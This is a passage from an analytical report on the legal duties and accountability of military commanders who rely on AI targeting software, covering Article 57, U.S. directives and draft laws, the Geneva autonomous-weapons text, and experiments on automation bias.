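3. The reliability of targeting software varies with the place, the sensor and the enemy, and its users usually cannot judge it from the output alone.
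4. It is usually feasible for a staff to find out how the system has performed in similar conditions.

If these premises are true, a commander who relies on the system's output must know how reliable that output is in the current operation, or have sound advice about it.

The first premise comes directly from Article 57, and nobody seriously disputes it. Intelligence officers routinely grade their informants, which answers the objection to the second premise that soldiers rely on informants without knowing their error rates. As with satellite navigation, it is enough for a commander to know when the software tends to be right, without understanding how it works.

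The third premise is true when the system gives a man's name with a score beside it, but not when it draws a box around a tank in a clear photograph, which an analyst can check by looking. The duty to understand the system therefore grows with how much the staff rely on its output, and someone who fully verifies the target from other sources may need to know very little about the software.

The fourth premise is the most vulnerable, because the manufacturer may keep test results secret or nobody may have tested the system in this war. But this does not excuse a commander who relies on the system. If nobody can find out how reliable a source is, it can contribute little to verification, so the staff need other evidence or should hold the attack.

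Article 57 refers to "those who plan or decide", which includes much of the staff, so the argument doesn't show that the commander must personally read test reports. It is enough if someone on the staff understands the system's limits and the commander hears about the ones that affect the decision. The argument seems sound in this limited form, though no international court has yet tested it in a case about targeting software.

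Article 57 could also be a reason to use software. Quéguiner argues that an attacker must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to get reliable information. If a force has a program that is demonstrably good at finding civilians near a target, it might break the law by not using it. To know whether the program is the most effective means available, the force again has to know how well it performs.

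### Four readings of the same duty

The ICRC reads the law as requiring humans to make the legal decisions. Its best argument is that proportionality involves a value judgement. A program can estimate that a strike will kill six people, but whether six deaths are excessive is not a fact that its training data could contain. The ICRC accepts that commanders may use computer analysis, but concludes that users must be able to understand and challenge a system's outputs, and must have some way to assess its limits in the specific context of use. It also considers that relying solely on one output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information. Some military lawyers disagree that humans must make the legal decisions. They argue that Article 57 prescribes an analysis, and that a machine might one day carry it out as well as a person. Even on that view, someone has to establish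 that the machine does it well.

Human Rights Watch worries more about speed and scale, and cites the lawyers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, who have written about the harm that fast decision-support systems do to civilians. On this reading, the legal problem can arise before the final approval. If software produces targets faster than people can examine them, an officer may follow every step of the procedure without being able to exercise the judgement that the law presupposes. The remedy would be to limit how many recommendations each person handles, since telling officers to be more careful gives them no more time. Human Rights Watch goes further and calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI, but existing law contains no such ban.

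The United States argues that existing law requires human judgement where it matters. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out this position, which American delegates developed in talks on autonomous weapons. They oppose a fixed standard of human control because a defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input than a munition circling over a city. The same reasoning applies to decision-support systems, since confirming a warship's position requires different checks from identifying a militant in a crowd.

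But an officer cannot tell from a flexible standard whether the checks so far are enough. The standard may also imply more than its supporters emphasise. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) cites Heather Roff's argument that meaningful human judgement requires the people who deploy a system to understand how it will operate in realistic conditions, and requires the force to test it well enough to tell them. This is very close to the inference from Article 57.

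The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, reports that the Israeli military called its Lavender system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that its systems were designed to help human analysts, not replace them. Israel says that legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers review proposed targets, and that only a commander can decide to use force. If the reviewers start from the underlying intelligence, errors in Lavender's output waste their time, but they still form their own judgment. If they accept the system's conclusion instead, its accuracy becomes central to the legality of the attack.

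None of the four would let a commander transfer responsibility to a machine. They disagree mostly about how much scrutiny human judgement requires and whether a force can be trusted to provide it without more specific rules.

### Relying on other people's checks

A commander cannot repeat every test or interview every source, and the law doesn't require it. Quéguiner observes that planners nearly always depend on intelligence others have gathered, and cannot be expected to know a target first-hand. Planners are still responsible if they receive reliable intelligence and reach the wrong decision through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. The intelligence services are responsible for any unreliable information they supply.

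A commander may rely on tests and legal reviews by specialists if there is good reason to think they cover the present use. But the commander cannot ignore warning signs, such as a pilot's report that the last two targets identified as launchers were lorries.

Coalitions make this harder. The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has ninety seconds to act on a recommendation from an ally's system, which gives it a confidence score of 0.94. Intelligence officers whom the commander has never met built the case over sixteen hours. The Australians neither built nor reviewed the software, but they must comply with Australian law whatever standard the ally applied. The Cove proposes five questions for the legal officer as a possible safeguard. The first is whether the staff can identify the target as lawful from evidence independent of the AI. This question is useful because the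 staff can sometimes answer it quickly, even if none of them knows how the model works. If the answer is no, ninety seconds will rarely be enough to find out how far to trust the model.

### Time pressure and who creates it

The time available affects which precautions are feasible. If a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town, the force attacking the launcher cannot wait two hours for another drone, because civilians could die in the meantime. Quéguiner accepts that sudden targets call for an accelerated analysis using criteria set in advance, but insists that the procedure leave room for practical precautions. In Iraq in 2003, American estimates of civilian harm reportedly worked fairly well for planned targets and much less well for targets that appeared suddenly.

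In other cases, the attacker creates the time pressure. A headquarters might give one officer thirty seconds to review each recommendation, although most of the targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow. Human Rights Watch argues that a party to a conflict cannot choose to shorten the time for verification and then use the lack of time as an excuse.

The counter-argument is that speed is often a military necessity. A slow force may lose soldiers or let the enemy escape, and military considerations are part of what makes a precaution "feasible". Article 57 does not address pressure that the attacker creates, so its text does not settle the dispute.

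A better approach is to examine the decision that set the pace of approvals as well as the final decision to approve an attack. Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians in all "military operations", which Quéguiner reads as covering more than attacks, including troop movements and other preparations for combat. A senior officer who sets the pace of approvals during a campaign is arguably conducting such an operation. A headquarters that allows only thirty seconds for an approval may therefore have breached its duty, even if the approving officer did everything feasible in that time. This approach would also place the blame closer to the person who could have changed the system.

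### Whether weapons reviews cover advice

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Software that only gives advice is not a weapon in the ordinary sense.

The argument for reviewing targeting software anyway relies on the words "means or method". A program that determines which houses a commander considers attacking affects how the force fights, perhaps more than a new type of bomb would. But if everything that influences an attack were a means of warfare, states would have to review maps and spreadsheets. The most sensible approach is probably to decide by the software's role, reviewing programs that nominate targets or estimate civilian casualties but not those that schedule fuel deliveries. States have not agreed on this. Article 36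 also does not bind states outside the Protocol as a treaty rule, although one of them, the United States, reviews the legality of weapons under its own policy.

According to The Cove, lawyers debate whether states should repeat the review when developers later update, retrain or replace the underlying model.

Even a thorough review establishes only whether a state may use the system lawfully, and perhaps under what conditions. It cannot establish that a particular building on a target list is a military objective. The review helps the commander mainly through the test results and restrictions it produces, provided that someone passes them on.

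### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose a targeting system labels a family's house an arms store, a major approves a strike, and eleven civilians die. Legal responsibility depends on what happened before the approval.

If the staff checked recent imagery and two independent sources, and all of them were misleading, the major probably made a reasonable mistake, which may not breach the duty to verify. The case is very different if the major knew that the system had been wrong in half of its urban tests and approved the strike without any further check. The Galić judges held that the crime of wilfully attacking civilians covers recklessness but not mere negligence. Recklessness here means roughly that the attacker knew of a serious risk and accepted it.

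In the difficult case, which lies between these two, nobody told the major about the failed tests and the major did not ask. An officer affected by automation bias sincerely believes that the house is an arms store. This honest mistake of fact can defeat a criminal charge because the officer did not intend to attack civilians, even if a more careful person would have noticed the error. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, which is harder for prosecutors to prove than the Galić standard. The rules therefore discourage officers from asking about a system's weaknesses, because an officer who asks is easier to convict than one who never does. Deliberately avoiding the truth can be evidence of knowledge or recklessness, but an ordinary lack of curiosity usually is not.

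Prosecutors also have to prove that the victim was a civilian, as the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held in the Blaškić case in 2004. The presumption of civilian status guides attackers before a strike, but it does not relieve the prosecution of this burden at trial. Criminal judges have still cited the presumption when defining civilians, as in a judgment reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, which compiles the law on international crimes.

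Command responsibility may not close the gap either. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and failed to take feasible measures to stop it. A colonel who learns that officers are approving strikes without looking at them must try to stop them. But criminal liability of this kind normally depends on a crime by a subordinate. Software cannot commit a crime, and if the analyst and the major made honest mistakes, there may have been no crime for the colonel to prevent.

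West is more optimistic and argues that command responsibility and state responsibility are enough to maintain accountability. She would give commanders predictable systems, training and discipline, so that they can fairly be held responsible for the systems they use. An officer who has been trained on a system's failures can hardly claim not to know about them. National military law can also punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime. American service members, for example, can be charged with negligent dereliction of duty.

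Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation, even if no guilty individual is identified. If the developer knew about the failed tests, the procurement office filed the report and the headquarters never circulated it, each person's fault may be too small for a criminal conviction. Those faults together can still be evidence that the state did not do everything feasible to verify the target.

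## What military directives and international texts require

A defence ministry can demand more than any treaty does. It can require officers to train on a system before they use it, and keep the system out of service until developers have tested it in realistic conditions. The United States has such rules for weapons, but its rules for software that only recommends targets are much looser. The international texts that mention automation bias are not legally binding.

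### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It binds the whole department, including the armed forces, but it is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the secretary of defense must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

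The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must build both so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase refers to broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require a person to control it by hand. An officer who sends an autonomous drone to hunt tanks in a particular valley for an hour might therefore comply without seeing the tanks the drone attacks.

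The rules on testing are more concrete. The armed services must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Once the weapon is in service, they must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. This addresses the problem of a classifier that does well in the desert and badly in a forest. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, but the directive sets no minimum threshold of reliability. One senior official is supposed to oversee work on such thresholds.

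The services must certify that operators know the system's capabilities and can use it lawfully. They must also review their training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" in realistic conditions, including what the enemy might do to it. Lawyers can infer a similar duty from the treaty rules on precautions, but here it is explicit. However, it requires the services to provide training, and doesn't require a commander to know anything in particular before a given attack, such as how often the system has been wrong that month.

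The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand. It must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, give feedback on the system's status, and make clear how to turn functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. These rules could make the system less opaque, but an interface could satisfy them without showing how often the system mistakes lorries for launchers.

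U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not mention automation bias. Its definition of a failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction", which arguably covers an operator who trusts the system too much. But according to the department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the policy's purpose is to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If a classifier labels a family's house an arms store and a commander approves the strike, the commander intended to hit the house, though not a family. The definition therefore fits a missile that locks on to the wrong vehicle much better than it fits a missile that hits the target a misled commander approved.

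Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. At the second stage, the officials must verify that operators and commanders have adequate training and use it to understand the system's limits. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some defensive systems, such as those that protect a ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the U.S. Congress' defence act for fiscal 2026, requires the secretary of defense to inform the defence committees of any waiver, with the reasons, within 30 days. The general duties to test weapons and train people are in a different part of the directive, so they should still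 apply when the review is waived.

### The gap for targeting software

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers weapon systems that identify possible targets, point them out to operators or rank targets that operators have selected, as long as an operator makes the final selection. These functions include a lot of decision support, but the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems "that are not weapon systems".

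Suppose a company sells the armed forces two copies of the same classifier. They install one in an armed drone, where it draws boxes around vehicles for the crew. That copy is part of a weapon system, so the directive's rules on testing, interfaces and training apply. They install the other on a server at headquarters, where it searches video from a whole province and gives analysts a list of vehicles to consider for attack by any available aircraft. This copy could influence far more strikes, but the directive probably does not cover it. A lawyer might argue that a program connected directly to a launcher is part of the weapon, but that argument is harder to make for software like Maven, which supports many weapons and many staff at once.

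The headquarters copy still falls under the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which apply to all its AI capabilities. Under these principles, relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", and each capability should have well-defined uses and be tested for those uses throughout its life. A staff that followed them would not use a summarising tool to nominate targets without testing it for that purpose. But the principles are very general and omit most of the detail that makes the directive useful, such as tests against an adaptive enemy and certification of operators.

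### The 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is about AI in national security. It applies to the Pentagon (which it calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security functions. It concerns AI in general, so it covers targeting software whether or not it is part of a weapon.

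Several of the memorandum's provisions are relevant to what a commander knows. The agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable and robust. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Few of the classifiers that armed forces have publicly described would meet that definition. Within 120 days, the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had to create a curriculum to teach relevant staff about the capabilities and limitations of current AI. They also had to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, which the government will publish only "where appropriate".

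The memorandum mentions neither automation bias nor human judgement. Its clause holding commanders accountable concerns civil liberties and unlawful surveillance, and has little to do with whether a target list is accurate. The memorandum's main aim is speed. It requires the agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and states that earlier administrations slowed adoption with bureaucracy.

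The White House also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced or published a new version, so the 2023 version is the latest whose contents are publicly known. It is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or issued an update without publicity.

The order worried some members of Congress. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect the Pentagon to keep testing weapons, since soldiers don't want a missile that turns back on them. It is a weaker reason to expect good tests of targeting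 software, because the whole staff may mistake a wrong name on a list for a success.

A defence official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is a stronger commitment than the 2023 directive, which allows autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service also points out that American policy does not prohibit them. The official's statement may well be true of decision-support software, but a commander cannot learn from it what the human in the loop has to know or check.

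### The Senate's draft law

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for military AI in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization act, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The draft would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and to design and use the systems so that commanders and operators keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force. It also encourages the Pentagon to use more AI and autonomous weapons.

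According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate levels of human judgement. The word "plan" would extend the directive's standard from weapons to the work of a targeting staff. But the bill does not explain what that judgement would look like, so the standard would remain vague.

The more practical provisions cover supervision and records. Operators would have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene and take manual control. The systems would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. After a bad strike, an investigator could see what the software recommended and why, but would still need to know what the officer looked at before approving it, which the record might not show. The reports of near misses could be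 even more useful, because they would include cases where an analyst caught the error, which are normally invisible.

The bill would also make the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills of its personnel. An analyst who has not identified a vehicle unaided for two years may be unable to check and correct a classifier's recommendations. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure systems work in realistic conditions, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

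The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, telling it to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. Congress seems not to have finished the act by late 2026, but the evidence is indirect, from coverage of a different provision on a new command for autonomous warfare. In October, the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* treated the final act as still open. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the Pentagon planned to work with Congress that month on powers for the command. The status of the human-judgement provisions is unclear.

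### The 2023 Political Declaration

The text that deals most directly with automation bias is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the American State Department issued in November 2023. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations. The training should enable them to make judgements that suit the context and should reduce the risk of automation bias.

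This provision is unusually relevant to commanders because it covers people who approve the use of a system, including officers who approve targets without using the software themselves, and because it applies to more than weapons. The declaration's description of military AI includes decision-support systems, so the provision covers software running on a server at headquarters.

But the declaration is only a political commitment, so a state that endorsed it and trained nobody would break no law, and no court could hear a complaint. Officers would have to follow the provision only if their own armed forces made it an order. The declaration also sets no minimum for the training. A slide telling officers to beware of automation bias would arguably count, and experiments would have to test whether such warnings change anyone's behaviour.

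### The Geneva text on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. They work through a group of governmental experts that decides by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, the group drafted elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

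Under the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that people understand an autonomous weapon's capabilities and limitations, and its likely effects in different circumstances. To do this, they should test the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and train its operators and those in the responsible chain of command. They should also provide understandable interfaces and take measures to prevent or reduce automation bias "as much as possible". Most of these provisions use "should". The draft reserves stronger language mainly for points that follow from existing law, such as the ban on using inherently indiscriminate weapons.

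All this applies only to autonomous weapons. The text does not cover a program that gives an officer a list of targets and waits for a decision. This is odd, because automation bias is mainly a problem for people who receive recommendations. With an autonomous weapon, the bias would have to affect other decisions, such as where to send the weapon or whether to stop it when something looks wrong.

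The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to it and that the text was not yet public. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report at a meeting the following week. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a range of measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons. The December draft was more specific about who has to understand what. The chair did not mention its provisions on training for the chain of command or on automation bias, but he was only summarising, so it is unclear whether the final report keeps them.

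The evidence for some other changes is better. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relies on Washington Post reporting, states that the two countries got several safeguards removed in the last stage of the talks. One would have required a human to verify a military target identified by AI before a strike. The negotiators also removed requirements that systems work "predictably" and "reliably", and a provision on ethical considerations. The Austrian delegate gave a similar account without naming anyone, and complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

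Not all of these removals weaken the text compared with the December draft. That draft had no explicit requirement for a human to verify each target and did not use the words "predictably" or "reliably". Negotiators apparently added these safeguards during 2026 and then took them out. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered three days before the adoption, supports this by praising provisions on predictability and reliability in that week's draft. The December draft did mention ethical considerations, so if the press report is right, the adopted text is weaker on that point.

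The wording on human control may also have changed. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch urged states to put "human" before both nouns. In a United Nations transcript of the session just before the adoption, the Turkish delegate referred to "control and human judgment", which suggests that states did not make this change. If they did not, a state could argue that an automated safeguard counts as control.

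In the same transcript, the chair explained that whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that personnel have chosen and a class of targets from which the system chooses. An officer who tells a weapon to attack "tanks," rather than "those six tanks on the ridge," has left the selection to the machine. Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction, so American policy and the Geneva text seem to agree on this point.

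States agreed on the wording of the text but not on its force. Turkey stated for the record that "must" reflects only a state's existing obligations, and that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. Russia told the later meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

At the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026, states gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, according to Anews, a Turkish outlet. The instrument could become a binding protocol, but states have not agreed that it will. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, argued that a binding treaty was still possible. Even a binding treaty would probably not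 cover software that only advises, unless states widen the scope of the text.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Who must follow it | Does it cover software that only advises? | Who should understand the system | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | U.S. Defense Department | Mostly not | Operators and commanders | Not mentioned |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | U.S. national security agencies | Yes | "Relevant personnel" | Not mentioned |
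| Political Declaration (2023) | Nobody is legally bound | Yes | People who use AI or approve its use | Training should reduce it |
| Geneva draft (December 2025) | Nobody is legally bound | No | Operators and the chain of command | States should prevent or reduce it |

None of these texts fully meets the needs of the commander in the earlier examples. An American colonel who approves targets from a list made by software has orders that require training on weapons, general principles that call for an "appropriate understanding" of AI, and a political declaration that mentions her exact problem but gives her no orders. If she asks for the system's false-positive rate and the staff cannot provide it, none of these texts clearly forbids her to go ahead, though the law of armed conflict might.

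### From text to practice

The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidelines for responsible AI, according to an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The review, described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), covered ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets and help with tactical decisions. The GAO compared the projects with six tenets for responsible AI, including testing and real-time monitoring, that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo.

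Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. A lack of monitoring may be the more serious problem for a commander, because the only accuracy figure available would then be the one from the original test.

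The review covered a small sample of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the projects reviewed were at an early stage, and the officials were describing their own work, so the review can't show what share of targeting systems fall short. It does show that the guidance is optional in practice. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, which does not have the force of a departmental instruction.

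The officials also said they needed more access to people who understand the guidelines. The Pentagon has a division for this, with authority to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had hired only three, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the other posts. Three people cannot closely follow 300 projects, let alone explain to commanders what the test results mean for a particular operation.

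*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses raised a related criticism at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. They said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Their testimony was expert opinion, not a measurement of how often officers approve strikes without checking. But the logic is sound, because a record of approval proves only that an officer pressed a button, not that the officer watched the video, knew the system's error rate or had time to refuse.

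### The case for flexible standards

Defenders of the American approach reply, as American delegates did in the talks on autonomous weapons, that no fixed standard suits every system. A 2018 government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, adds that the right level of human judgement can differ even between functions of the same weapon. Suppose a rule required an officer to study every target for ten minutes. Missiles fired at a ship would hit it before the officer had finished, but ten minutes might be far too little to establish that a man in a crowded town is a fighter.

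Technology also changes faster than rules. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months, and Horowitz said the drafters of the 2023 directive designed it to adapt to new technologies. A detailed rule written for the classifiers of 2018 would be of little help to a staff that now uses language models.

These arguments are convincing about how much time and control a person needs, but less so about what that person should know. An auditor also can't use a word like "appropriate" to find a violation. Someone has to interpret the word for each system, and the GAO's findings suggest that the Pentagon has very few people to do so.

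A force could keep the flexible standard and still add fixed rules about information. It could forbid staff to use a targeting system in untested conditions unless the commander knows they are untested and accepts the risk. It could require staff to record in the target folder which facts came from software and who checked them. A captain defending a ship and a colonel approving a strike in a town need very different amounts of time, but both could receive the system's latest error rates before the operation begins.

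## Laboratory experiments on deference and time pressure

A colonel who knows a targeting system's error rates may still accept its recommendations without checking them. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied why people do this by giving volunteers simulated tasks and a computer aid that is sometimes wrong. If researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the aid, they can attribute any reliable difference between the groups to the aid.

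### Why people defer

The simplest explanation for deference is that checking a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. Accepting may take one click, while checking means opening other files and comparing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Targeting software could create the same problem if it required analysts to give a written reason for rejecting a target but not for approving one.

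People may also treat the computer as an authority that knows more than they do. In the same experiment, people with more favourable attitudes towards AI were less likely to correct it. This is weaker evidence of a cause, because researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, and people who like AI may also differ in other ways.

Another explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with the machine. People often make less effort in a group than alone, and they may treat a computer aid as another member of the group. An analyst who would never nominate a house as a target on a hunch might do so if the software has also flagged it, because the decision no longer feels entirely her own. This explanation is hard to test directly because reduced effort looks the same whatever its cause. Experiments in which people made fewer errors when they expected to account for their accuracy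 give it some support.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review the earlier experiments and explain automation bias mainly in terms of attention. They connect it with complacency, the reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. An officer who is also answering the radio and updating a map will tend to neglect whatever the software seems to be handling well.

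In their model, a person's attitude to automation, the system's record and the workload together determine how much attention the person gives to checking. Checking less usually does no visible harm, because the system is usually right, so the person tends to check even less with each uneventful hour. A failure that the person notices can reverse this. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than a period of faultless operation did.

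Reduced monitoring can lead to errors of both omission and commission. But Manzey and colleagues also found that people who follow wrong advice have sometimes tried to check it. Some look at only part of the relevant information, while others look at the contradictory evidence but dismiss it or don't take it in. A computer record that an analyst opened the drone video therefore doesn't prove that she checked the target.

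### The founding experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) gave one of the first clear demonstrations of automation bias. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. All the volunteers also had instruments that correctly showed what was happening.

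When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without it. The students with the aid also made errors of commission, following recommendations that contradicted both their training and the instruments.

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report from Skitka's research group, explains that general carelessness cannot account for the missed events, because people without an aid faced the same ones and did better. The aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

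A few years later, Cummings and Guerlain tested a weapon-control task in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. The U.S. Navy was developing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and it wanted to know how much help to give them. The researchers trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half, then gave them a printed table of missiles and targets and asked them to choose which missile to redirect to a new target. Each student did the task once with a computer's ranking of the possible missiles and once without it. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

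Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether or not it was correct. The ranking did not significantly change their overall accuracy, but students given a wrong recommendation made significantly more mistakes than those given a correct one (p = 0.024, meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if the quality of the advice had no effect).

This is suggestive but limited evidence of automation bias. The test compared good advice with bad advice, so it does not show that the students given bad advice would have done better with none. Those students also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, which may have made their task harder. Cummings and Guerlain accept that their test does not establish a cause, but they found the result worrying enough to change the design. In the next prototype, the software would find the missiles that could reach a target but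 would not recommend one.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested more directly whether sorting information is safer than recommending an action. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, 18 people chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy unit in a "sensor to shooter" exercise. One aid organised the information about the possible pairings. Three others gave advice, ranging from a ranked list to a single recommendation. The aids were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

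Reliable aids made people faster. When a usually reliable aid made a mistake, people's accuracy fell more with the decision aids than with the aid that only organised information. At 60 per cent reliability, both types of aid reduced people's accuracy when they were wrong.

This is probably because people who receive sorted information still have to compare the options, and may notice that something is wrong as they do. A recommendation lets them skip the comparison. To reject it, they have to make the comparison anyway, which they will do only if they already suspect an error. An analyst who receives only the message "strike vehicle 4" may not think about a nearby hospital, but would have to if given a list of vehicles and their distances from it.

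Cummings and Guerlain cite a similar result from Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who studied pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots did better with accurate advice than with no aid, but worse with wrong advice. Sarter and Schroeder recommended displays that describe the situation rather than recommend an action, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. However, when Manzey and colleagues compared three aids that did different amounts of the work, complacency and automation bias appeared with all of them. Rovira's experiment, which was also very small, is a good reason to be careful with recommendations, but not to assume that people will check a description.

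### Why a steady record weakens vigilance

Constant reliability can make a system's users less likely to notice when it fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed the same for some people and alternated between high and low for others.

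After about 20 minutes, people using a system whose accuracy stayed constant caught far fewer of its failures than people using one whose accuracy varied. This happened even when the constant system was mediocre, so the cause was its consistency and not just high accuracy. People seem to stop asking how well a consistent system works, while changes in accuracy remind them to keep watching. When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures with either system, which supports the explanation that they missed failures because their attention was elsewhere.

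An armed force should not make its software less reliable to keep its officers alert. Suppose one system makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and its users catch 80 per cent of them, so 40 get through. A better system makes only 20 mistakes, but its users have relaxed and catch just 30 per cent, so 14 get through. The better system is still safer, but a headquarters that expected people to keep catching 80 per cent would predict four undetected mistakes instead of 14.

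### What time pressure changes

Time pressure should increase deference, because the easiest way for an officer with ten seconds to save time is to accept the recommendation on the screen without checking it. But a person in a hurry could also act on a first impression and ignore the aid, especially if its output takes time to read.

People make more mistakes when they hurry and the software usually does not, so greater deference under time pressure is not necessarily greater bias. To test whether time pressure worsens automation bias, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the software's advice is wrong.

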